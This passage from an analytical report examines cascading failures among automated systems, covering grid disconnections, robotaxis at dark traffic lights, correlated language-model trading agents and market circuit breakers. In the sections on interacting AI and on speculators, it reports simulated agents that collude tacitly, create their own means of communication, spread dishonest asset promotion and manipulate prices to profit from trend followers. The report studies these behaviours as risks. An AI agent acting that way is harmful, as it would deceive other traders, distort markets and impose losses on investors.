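The obvious remedy is ride-through, a requirement to stay connected during brief disturbances. The electronics in wind and solar plants once caused a similar problem by disconnecting too readily, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019.

Rules for data centers came later. Background papers in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) acknowledge that planning studies had failed to predict the many losses since 2022. The papers include a draft alert that would ask grid companies to collect data centers' protection settings and use them in simulations, but companies could ignore these requests without penalty. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year (FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational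 Load Integration*, 2026).

NERC's proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the federal commission in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards will not set a minimum for ride-through, but NERC expects to add one in 2027. PJM's proposal would set a minimum from 16 January 2027, though existing sites would have at least a year to comply. Texas put its own ride-through rules into effect in August 2026.

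PJM says its rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. This is plausible, but compliance would expose data centers to more risk, while most of the benefit would go to other users of the grid. Savalia points out that a disturbance would reach further into the building before the backup system took over, and that some existing equipment cannot meet such requirements. Savalia also wants power companies to disclose how their lines reconnect, since data center operators cannot adjust their counters to a sequence they do not know.

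### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

Disconnections in response to high voltage did much more damage on 28 April 2025, when almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. In its final report, an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to a combination of power oscillations, inadequate voltage control and rapid disconnections of power plants.

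The disconnections caused further disconnections because of reactive power, which flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the voltage was. When high voltage made such a plant disconnect, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose further for the plants still connected.

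In the half hour before the blackout, operators acted to reduce oscillations in the European grid, and some of their measures raised the voltage. Just before 12:33 p.m., a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected plants producing 355 MW. About 20 seconds later, plants in several other provinces started to disconnect, bringing the total loss to more than 2,000 MW. The grid collapsed less than 30 seconds after the Granada trip.

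The loss of power plants lowered the frequency, and automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance. This is the standard defense against low frequency, but removing demand also raises voltage, as it did in Virginia, so the cuts made the high voltage worse. A Spanish government inquiry found that some plants had apparently disconnected before the voltage reached the level they were supposed to withstand. Better settings at those plants would have helped, but a plant that disconnected at the correct level would still have raised the voltage for its neighbors.

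The blackout stopped trains, brought down mobile networks and left many shops unable to accept cards, but these failures did little to prolong it. The damaging feedback stayed within the power system, though it passed through equipment owned by many companies.

### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across about a third of the city. At one point, 130,000 customers had no power (Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the road or pulled over with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service until the following evening (Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, 2025).

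Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. It reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that their requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Waymo says the delays added to the congestion "in some cases", but it blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut.

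City officials told residents to stay home, and police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road immediately. Waymo described the suspension as its own decision, made after officials had urged people to keep the streets clear for emergency services. The figure of 7,000 crossings does not show how much the cars contributed to the disruption, because Waymo did not say how many cars stopped or for how long.

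The confirmation system could work in a small outage and fail in a large one. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes and ask for help at one signal in five. They send 40 requests a minute. If the staff can answer only 30, a queue grows until about 250 cars are waiting. It stops growing then because waiting cars send no new requests, and the other 750 send 30 a minute. At that point, each request takes more than eight minutes to answer, and a quarter of the fleet is standing in traffic at any moment. In an outage with half as many dark signals, the cars would send only 20 requests a minute, and hardly any would wait.

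A lone car would have received its answer promptly, so the problem came from the cars' interaction rather than a fault in each car. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the support system treats every car as independent.

Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation rules out of caution when its service was smaller. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue, but more crossings would then depend on the cars' software alone. Because the cars share the same software, an error in it could affect the entire fleet.

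### Scenarios for interacting AI

More varied AI systems could pass disruptions between sectors in other ways. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, examines risks that arise when several agents interact and that could harm a large part of society. The researchers reviewed examples from earlier literature and wrote two scenarios, one about a smart grid and one about social welfare.

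In the smart grid scenario, AI agents help to trade and manage electricity. It contains four patterns:

- Trading agents herd and make prices more volatile.
- Agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.
- Different kinds of agents interact in ways that make the market chaotic.
- Agents develop their own means of communication.

Herding is the pattern closest to the Virginia events. If 100,000 households each let an agent control a five-kilowatt battery, and every agent starts charging at the same low price, demand rises by 500 MW, a third of the demand that left the grid in July 2024.

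The welfare scenario has a fifth pattern, implicit social scoring, in which interacting agents in effect rate people even though nobody meant to build a rating system. This harm would develop gradually, without the sudden failure that draws attention to a blackout.

The researchers build a taxonomy of risks from the literature and the scenarios. It includes only risks that emerge from the interaction of more than one agent and harm the whole system or a large part of it. One newly identified category covers the risks of agents leaving a system, as the data centers did. The researchers also use Jochen Fromm's classification of emergent behavior, which distinguishes types partly by their feedback, to find out which types are likely to produce systemic risks.

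The scenarios are constructed examples based on recent research, not observations of working systems. They can help engineers decide what to test, but they provide no evidence of how often such failures happen or how strong the feedback would be in a real electricity market or welfare office.

### How far these cases concern AI

Most of the harmful responses in the power grid followed fixed rules. A counter in Virginia or a voltage relay in Spain compares a measurement with a limit, and it acts the same way whether or not the building it serves runs AI. AI contributed to the Virginia events mostly indirectly, through the growth in computing that has concentrated so much electricity demand in one area. NERC's January 2026 review found that cryptocurrency mines also reduced their demand after voltage dips (NERC, 2026).

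The San Francisco stoppage involved AI more directly, because AI drove the cars and determined when to request help. But the bottleneck was the limited number of staff available to answer those requests. A simpler program that requested confirmation at every dark traffic signal would have filled the queue even faster.

Darius and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include a heating controller, so the data centers' protective systems would also count. This definition is reasonable for studying feedback, since the loop gain depends on how strongly systems respond, not how they decide. It is less useful for judging whether AI makes the problem worse. NERC could explain the 2024 event largely by the protective systems' trigger of three dips within one minute. An agent based on a language model may respond differently each time it faces the same situation, which makes its behavior harder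 to predict. That variation could also keep many agents from disconnecting at once, provided they do not all vary in the same direction.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a large cascade among independently built AI systems in different sectors. The October 2025 Amazon outage affected many industries, but mainly because they depended on the same provider. Financial supervisors are also concerned about this kind of dependence. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vincent Boulanin and colleagues describe hypothetical accidents with AI agents in laboratories, government services and cyber defense. Their main historical precedent is the 2010 flash crash, which began and ended within financial markets.

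The lack of a documented case is evidence against very large cascades, which would be hard to miss, but weaker evidence against small ones. Power companies record voltage and frequency continuously, and NERC could question equipment owners on both sides. But a company whose AI agent causes trouble elsewhere may see only a completed task in its records, much as the data center operators saw a successful switch to backup power.

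Boulanin and colleagues also point out that AI companies do not routinely test how their agents interact with those of other companies. They propose neutral test environments where agents from several developers can interact. To detect risks that cross sectors, these environments would also have to include the other sector's automatic equipment. For example, a test with every data center in Virginia would have missed the July 2024 problem if it had left out the power line's repeated attempts to reconnect.

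## Financial agents built on shared language models, 2021–2026

Data centers in Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time partly because companies had reused the same designs across campuses. Something similar could happen in finance, where firms are building AI agents on the same few foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that support many products. Kohli cites figures that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and that three providers received 88% of business spending on model access. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions.

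Nobody has large-scale records of what such agents trade, so researchers use tests of the models' answers, laboratory games, simulations and theory to study whether the agents act alike and whether this moves markets.

### A more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Before chatbots became widespread, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group can do worse when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the methods they used before.

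A simplified example, which is not theirs, shows why. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is much better than the others. A firm's own assessor ranks her first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 25% of the time. An algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they work from the same ranking. The firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. The other firm hires her only if the algorithm ranked her second, which happens 20% of the time, so one of them hires her in 80% of cases. With separate assessors, the first firm hires her only 50% of the time. If it misses her, the other firm's assessor judges the remaining two candidates afresh and picks her 62.5% of the time. Overall, one of the firms hires her in 81.25% of cases, although both used a less accurate method.

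Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. If the firms are equally likely to choose first, each has a 40% chance of hiring her when both use it. A firm that went back to its assessor would lower its chance to 37.5%. As on Braess's road network, the group does worse when everyone makes the choice that is better for them individually.

The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on such losses in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision makers, does not seem to be a grave risk there. But in these models, firms make each choice only once. In a financial market, each trade changes the price the next trader sees, so errors can build up.

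### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models helps only if their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time.

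Forecasts seem to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Although three different companies developed the models, the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. At the average correlation of 0.78, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Possible reasons include overlapping training text and similarities in architecture and training on human feedback.

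This figure probably overstates the similarity. The study defines an error as the difference between forecast and outcome, so a surprising event increases every forecaster's error. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no information.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the broader objection that any claim that models agree too much depends on an assumption about how often independent models would agree. Suppose two independent models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If all questions are equally hard, the models will be both right or both wrong 58% of the time. If each model instead gets 95% of an easy half right and 45% of a hard half, they will match about 70% of the time, even with no link between them.

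Why models agree matters less to a market than whether they do. If hard questions mislead every model, many agents will make the same bad trade when the market is confusing. The cause does matter for the remedy, because adding models cannot help much when the question itself misleads them. Models may still be able to vary without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research that found many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

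### Correlated trading, with good and bad information

Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has warned European regulators of "very strange, correlated trading behaviour" in strategies that language models generate (Risk.net, *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*). Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by giving seven models 64 trading situations that differed in the asset's price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions.

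If an asset worth $120 costs $100, buying it is correct, and agreement among models does no harm. The researchers therefore removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. The rest was still correlated, and more strongly among models that scored higher on general ability tests. Averaging over any number of models would remove only about half of a single model's variation.

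Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause. This evidence is thin because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. Weaker models may also have correlated less simply because their answers were more erratic.

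The researchers then simulated a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the value more closely. In a market with only agents, the average gap between price and value ranged from 1.33 to 2.10, depending on the model. Models that responded more strongly to a gap did better. Correlated trading was useful here because the agents had good information about the asset's value.

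In another test, every agent received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the agent to use a lower one. With only agents in the market, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times what it was with random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price toward the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were vague and mixed.

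A single agent given the same eight comments would probably have made the same mistake, so the error came mainly from a flaw the agents shared. The test was also severe, because no comment contradicted the false claim and the random traders could not read it. The test shows that agreement between agents can be harmful, but not how often real news would mislead them all.

False information can also spread from agent to agent. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which some agents promoted an asset dishonestly over a social network. With 100 agents, the market had an even chance of collapse when about 5 were dishonest. With 2,000 agents, it took about 44, a smaller share. Making agents follow others more closely hardly changed the result, but letting messages reach more agents made a collapse more likely. This difference is partly due to the definition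 of a collapse, which required the false claims to have spread widely.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Agents could also act alike by copying each other. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested for such herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by repeating a 2009 experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had conducted with 32 financial professionals in London. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.

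The players trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each player sees all earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50 and changes to reflect what each trade reveals. If the first player buys, the price rises to 70. If the second player then gets a hint that the asset is worth 0, the two hints cancel out, so the asset is worth 50 on average and the second player should sell at 70. In this version of the game, players always do best by following their own hints.

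The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price reacted more slowly to trades, so copying earlier players could sometimes be profitable. Across the versions, the models followed their own hints 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hints when trading in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models usually went against the crowd. When Hansen and Lee told them exactly when copying would be profitable, the models copied others more often but were still reluctant.

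These results are compatible with the correlated trading that Ross and colleagues found. Each player in the herding game had a separate hint, and Hansen and Lee did not study what happens when everyone relies on the same model. If eight agents follow independent hints that are each right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong less than once in 10,000 rounds. If they all follow the same hint, they will all be wrong in 30% of rounds, even without copying each other.

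The models also shared a color bias with people. They did well when green meant good news and red meant bad, but gave very few rational answers when the researchers swapped the colors. A misleading presentation like this could affect many agents at once, even if none of them tends to follow the crowd.

Results from other laboratory markets are mixed. Henning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, found that language models generally trade much closer to an asset's value than people do. But in *Machine Spirits* (2026), which tested 15 models, markets that combined different models varied widely without any outside shock, so a mixture of models does not guarantee a calm market. Agents that successfully pursued profit could also make prices more volatile.

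In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. An investor who expects many others to withdraw has a reason to do the same, because the fund may have to sell assets cheaply to pay them. The researchers compared language models with programs that learn by trial and error, a method the ECB, the euro area's central bank, describes as common in automated trading. The trial-and-error programs coordinated well but withdrew too much money when the fund might default.

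The language models understood the game better but had different expectations of each other. In the same situation, some withdrew and others stayed, according to an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). This is evidence that agents with similar training don't always act together. These differences also make their behavior harder to predict.

### A model of faster crises

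*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) analyzes a similar decision for the whole financial system. Investors either stay or run, where running means selling assets or withdrawing funding. A crisis occurs if the share who run reaches the system's resilience, θ. Staying costs an investor c and pays b if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing.

Each investor has slightly inaccurate information about θ, the share of investors whose exit would cause a crisis. An undecided investor cannot tell how many others will run and, in the model, considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is therefore θ. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, so it is worth θb − c on average, which is zero when θ = c/b. If staying costs 3 and pays 10, a system that cannot survive the loss of 30% of its investors will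 have a crisis, because investors expect one another to run.

More accurate information from AI does not move the threshold between survival and collapse, but it makes the outcome more abrupt. Above the threshold, fewer investors run unnecessarily, and below it nearly all of them run. If the agents rely mostly on the same public data, there may be no single threshold, and the same system could survive or collapse depending on what the agents expect one another to do.

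For speed, Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI investors always manage to get out, while human investors succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that use AI, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The threshold is then 30% with only human investors, 40% when half of investors use AI, and 50% when all of them do. A system that could survive losing 35% of its investors would be safe with only human investors, but not once half of them used AI.

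Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises faster and more severe. The prediction is theoretical, and they do not estimate p or μ. The formula also omits most of the incentive to act first, because everyone who gets out receives the same amount, however late. The threshold rises only because more withdrawals succeed. In their discussion, they argue convincingly that early sellers get better prices and so have a reason to hurry, but the equation does not include this effect. If people can already withdraw reliably through ordinary electronic systems, p is close to 1 and AI's speed adds little in this model.

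### A simulated advice industry

Kohli's October 2026 simulation is the most detailed. It models AI agents that manage portfolios for ordinary clients, using the returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the correlation of their opinions partly on measurements by Ross and colleagues.

Each day, the agents assess shares, choose portfolios, check their risk and trade. Their trades move prices, and the new prices feed into the next risk check. Half of the agents have a volatility target. An agent with a 10% target halves its shareholdings if measured volatility rises to 20%. After a 15% loss, 30% of agents halve their holdings. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price movements, so the agents trade more on those days.

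Kohli calculates that the opinions of all these agents vary as much as those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are. At the chatbot market shares of September 2026, two random clients have a 66% chance of using the same provider. Opinions from different providers have a correlation of 0.48. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in opinions comes from each client's personal circumstances, so the correlation between two clients is

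0.6 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.48) = 0.49,

and the effective number is 1/0.49, or about 2.0. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise it only to 3.5. The assumption about personal circumstances matters more. At 80% instead of 40%, the effective number would be about 6.

In this simulation, the whole market falls when the risk rules make agents reduce all their shareholdings together. Similar opinions do not cause market-wide selling, because an agent that likes one company usually buys its shares by selling another's. Clients therefore crowd into the same shares, but the market as a whole changes little.

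Kohli measures tail losses, the market falls that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of five-day periods. These were at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at a 5% share and 2.16% at 15%. They were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients. The ratio at a 5% share is estimated at 1.82, with a margin of error of 0.79, so the difference could be much smaller or larger.

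Kohli also replayed past declines with agents managing 10% of the market:

| Decline | Largest fall without agents | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.53 points deeper |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.48 points shallower |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.78 points deeper |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.58 points deeper |
| 2022 | 17.8% | No clear change |

The agents made the sudden crash of 2020 worse by 8.58 percentage points. In 2008 they pushed prices down by up to 6% during the decline, but they did not lower the market's lowest point. They had sold early in the long decline and started buying again as volatility eased, before prices reached the bottom. The 2020 crash happened too quickly for them to do this.

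These simulated replays do not estimate what would have happened. They represent other investors only by a rule for how far each order moves the price. Real investors might have bought the cheap shares and limited the fall, or predicted the agents' sales and sold first, as some traders did in 1987.

### Changing the rules or the models

Kohli tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market:

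| Change | Effect on tail losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | No measurable change |
| Opinions that depend more on each client | 6% larger |
| Random noise in opinions, at the highest level | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
| A cap on agents' trading when it reaches 20% of daily volume | 35% smaller |
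| Spread trades, different settings and the cap together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and the cap applied on only 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when Kohli used it alone. Random noise helped AI agents divide themselves between two servers in the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, but here it made agents reverse decisions and trade far more often, without making them respond differently to a rise in volatility.

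The best remedy depends on the risk rule. When all agents had volatility targets, varying the settings reduced tail losses by 65%, while spreading the trades over time reduced them by only 19%. Every agent detected the same rise in volatility, and most of that rise came from outside events, so slower trading could not remove it. When all agents instead sold after losses, spreading the trades reduced tail losses by 34%, compared with an uncertain 8% from varying the settings. Slower selling lowered prices less, so fewer other clients exceeded their loss limits.

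### Synchronization with little feedback

Kohli built an index to help regulators predict tail losses. It combines the daily variation in the agents' total trading, market volatility, the effect of trades on prices and an estimate of the loop gain. Kohli calibrated the index on 160 simulated economies with random settings and tested it on another 80. It explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses. The concentration of providers explained none of this variation, and the similarity of opinions explained 12%.

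The index did equally well without the loop gain. This suggests that most of the harm in the simulation comes from synchronization, not feedback. The agents see the same rise in volatility and sell on the same days, and they would do so even if their own sales had no effect on volatility. Even in an especially unfavorable test, where every agent had risk rules and agents managed 20% of the market, the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, which makes an initial fall 6% larger.

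Kohli's comparison of these agents to the portfolio insurers of 1987 is only partly right by this measure. Both sell by formula in a falling market, but the insurers' own sales may have driven much of their later selling, while Kohli's agents mostly react to the same outside events. This also explains why different risk settings are so effective, since they spread the sales over more days.

Feedback could still be important in a real market. The estimate counts only trading that follows the previous day's price change, although the risk rules react to volatility and losses that build up over longer periods. The simulation also runs in daily steps, so it cannot contain a feedback loop like the one of May 2010, which lasted minutes. Most importantly, Kohli's square-root rule for price impact limits any cascade. In one test, Kohli let buyers withdraw more when markets were under stress. At the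 strongest setting, price distortion grew without limit in one of three simulated economies. With the combined remedy, all three stayed stable.

### The dispute over model diversity

Nagaraj and Lee had reached a very different conclusion about remedies two months before Kohli. In their theory, a defect in a foundation model can make every agent built on it do harm at once, and adding more agents does not dilute this risk. They argue that monitoring and detection cannot remove the risk, and that lowering it requires limiting dependence on any single foundation model before something goes wrong.

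Dividing agents among several models makes the worst case less likely. If each model has a 1% chance each year of a serious defect and all agents use the same one, there is a 1% chance that they all fail. If they are split evenly over ten models with independent defects, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one group fails, but a failure usually affects only a tenth of the agents. The average harm is the same, but it is extremely unlikely that all the agents will fail.

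Kohli's simulation supports this argument for a failure at one provider. When a provider serving 80% of agents was affected by false pessimism for five days, the market fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the affected provider was one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider, the market fell by 1.2–1.3% regardless of how agents were divided among them.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about what makes agents act together. In Kohli's simulation, the risk rules are the same whichever provider an agent uses, so the finding that more providers do not reduce market-wide selling is largely built into the simulation. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the harmful action comes from the shared model. If firms let a language model decide when to reduce risk, changing providers could affect when they sell, and Kohli's result might no longer hold.

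Nagaraj and Lee also focus on a different kind of harm, from actions that nobody can undo, and they assume that no review can stop such an action in time. Their conclusion that detection does not help follows partly from this assumption. Kohli's agents, by contrast, sell shares, and a firm can delay or limit a sale before it is complete. Prices can also recover afterwards, although a client who sold at the bottom still has a loss.

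A further assumption is that different models fail independently. If capable models from different companies are as highly correlated as Ross and colleagues suggest, limiting each provider's share would protect against a faulty update at one company but not against a mistake that all the models make. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their own remedy has a related limit, because agents that rely on each other more under stress can move together even if they use different models.

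Neither Kohli nor Nagaraj and Lee have tested their remedies on real agents. Kohli's case against relying on model diversity is stronger for sell-offs caused by fixed risk rules, because the simulation uses real share returns and compares remedies directly. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are only illustrative, but their argument for diversity is better suited to defective or hacked models, where Kohli's results also favor it.

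### Speculators that exploit trend followers

Algorithms can also learn to act together because it is profitable. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations, conducted with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which several trading algorithms that were not language models received information about an asset's value. Each learned by trial and error, keeping a table of the expected profit from every action in every situation and updating it after each trade.

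The simpler algorithms often learned to trade cautiously, which kept profits high for all of them. When there was little random trading in the market, they held back because an aggressive trade led the others to retaliate. When there was a lot, they held back because a few unlucky losses had taught them to avoid aggressive trades, a pattern Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, they competed. Cautious trading makes it harder for other investors to trade and makes prices less informative about an asset's value.

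Algorithms that could plan ahead learned to manipulate prices. After good news, they bought until the price was above the asset's value, then sold to trend followers, who buy because a price has been rising. For example, if the value rises from 100 to 110, an algorithm that buys at 104 and waits for the price to settle at 110 earns 6. If the algorithms together drive the price higher and this one sells at 118, it earns 14, and the trend follower who bought at 118 loses 8 when the price returns to 110.

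The algorithms did this without communicating, and their higher profits depended on acting together, which makes the bubble an interaction effect. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe a market with few informed speculators and with arbitrageurs who have limited funds. Both conditions help the scheme, because many speculators would find it harder to act together, and well-funded arbitrageurs could sell the overpriced asset and push its price back down.

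AI agents that advise ordinary investors might become the trend followers in such a scheme. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Shuaiyu Chen and colleagues in which language models' forecasts relied on recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did. In the herding experiment, however, the models rarely followed the crowd, so it is unclear how easily speculators could exploit them.

Goldstein considers the simulations credible evidence about real markets because algorithms, unlike people, do not know whether they are in an experiment. This removes one source of error, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one, where trend followers might stop buying after repeated losses and new speculators might enter once the profits became visible. Goldstein acknowledges that no data exist on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check whether such schemes occur.

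## Safeguards and supervision, 1988–2026

The oldest safeguard against automated selling is the circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices fall too far. Because it stops everyone from trading, it works even if nobody knows who is using which program. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash, as the Brady task force had recommended. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. The halts give investors who look for undervalued shares time to decide whether to buy.

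The exchanges had set these thresholds in points, so they became stricter as share prices rose. In 1988, 250 points was about 12% of the Dow. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but that was only 4.5%. On 27 October the Dow crossed it at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in less than half an hour, which closed the market for the day. The Dow regained more than half of its loss the next day. In 1998, the exchanges replaced the points with percentages, starting at 10%.

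The new thresholds did not stop trading in the flash crash of May 2010. The Dow was down 9.2% at its lowest, and even a 10% fall that late in the afternoon would not have stopped trading. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7% and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

### Price bands for single shares

After the flash crash, regulators also added limits for individual shares. Since 2013, price bands have prevented trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes, which would make the one-cent trades in Accenture impossible today. The usual limit for large companies is 5%, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If orders stay stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

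The bands were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when the S&P 500 opened about 5% lower. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves.

Arbitrage normally keeps such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning, many of the underlying shares opened late or were paused. If 30% of a fund's holdings have no current price and could be worth 10% less than before, the fund could be worth 3% less than it seems. A cautious trader will then bid lower or not at all. The Vanguard Consumer Staples fund fell by as much as 32% while its holdings fell by about 9%. Trading pauses in the funds themselves then interrupted the arbitrage that would have closed such gaps.

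The price bands stopped individual prices from dropping to a cent, and the late openings would have caused trouble even without the bands. But a rule that protects each price separately can break the links between prices, which had also failed in 2010. Exchanges have since agreed that other markets should wait until a share's main exchange reopens trading in it. The main exchange can extend the pause if sellers still far outnumber buyers.

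### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index crossed both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% less than two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying that its harm had outweighed its benefits.

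It blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring the halt closer. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described this possibility in 1994. For example, each fall in an index might normally cause sales that lower it further by half as much, a loop gain of 0.5. Bad news that would lower the index by 2.5% on its own would then produce a total fall of 5%. If fear of being locked in doubles the selling, the gain rises to 1, and any further fall causes another of the same size until the market closes.

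China's thresholds made this especially likely because they were only two percentage points apart and the second shut the market until the next day. Anyone who needed cash had to sell as soon as trading resumed. But the halts were not the main reason for the decline. Shares rose on 8 January, the first day without the rule, yet Shanghai's main index lost more than a fifth of its value that month.

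### Evidence on the magnet effect

Fast selling just before a halt does not prove that the approaching halt caused it. Markets that have already fallen by 5% are usually volatile, so many would reach 7% under any rules. In a theoretical model by Hui Chen and colleagues, a circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as the threshold approaches, even though nobody panics. Evidence from real markets is less consistent.

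In 2003, David Cho and colleagues reported that share prices in Taiwan, which had a daily limit on price changes, accelerated toward the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of acceleration toward the lower limit, where fear of being unable to sell should matter most. In 2007, David Abad and Roberto Pascual reported no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a five-minute auction, so a trader who waited lost little time.

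US market-wide halts had their first real test since 1997 in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

None of the four halts led to a second one, unlike those in China. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. However, the exchanges were judging their own system, and three of the halts came within minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell beforehand. The Federal Reserve was also lending heavily and buying government bonds that month, so the halts cannot account for all of the eventual recovery.

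Stronger evidence for a magnet effect came from US money market funds, which many companies use like bank accounts. Since 2016, some funds had been allowed to block withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors left funds near this limit faster than other funds, although no fund blocked withdrawals. Funds near the limit also had less cash, which gave investors a reason to leave even without the rule. The SEC was still convinced enough of the danger to abolish the rule in 2023.

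A short pause seems safer than a long one, especially if the next threshold is far away. A halt also doesn't change the selling programs, so if they all start selling again when trading resumes, the pause helps only if it has brought in buyers.

### Limits inside each firm

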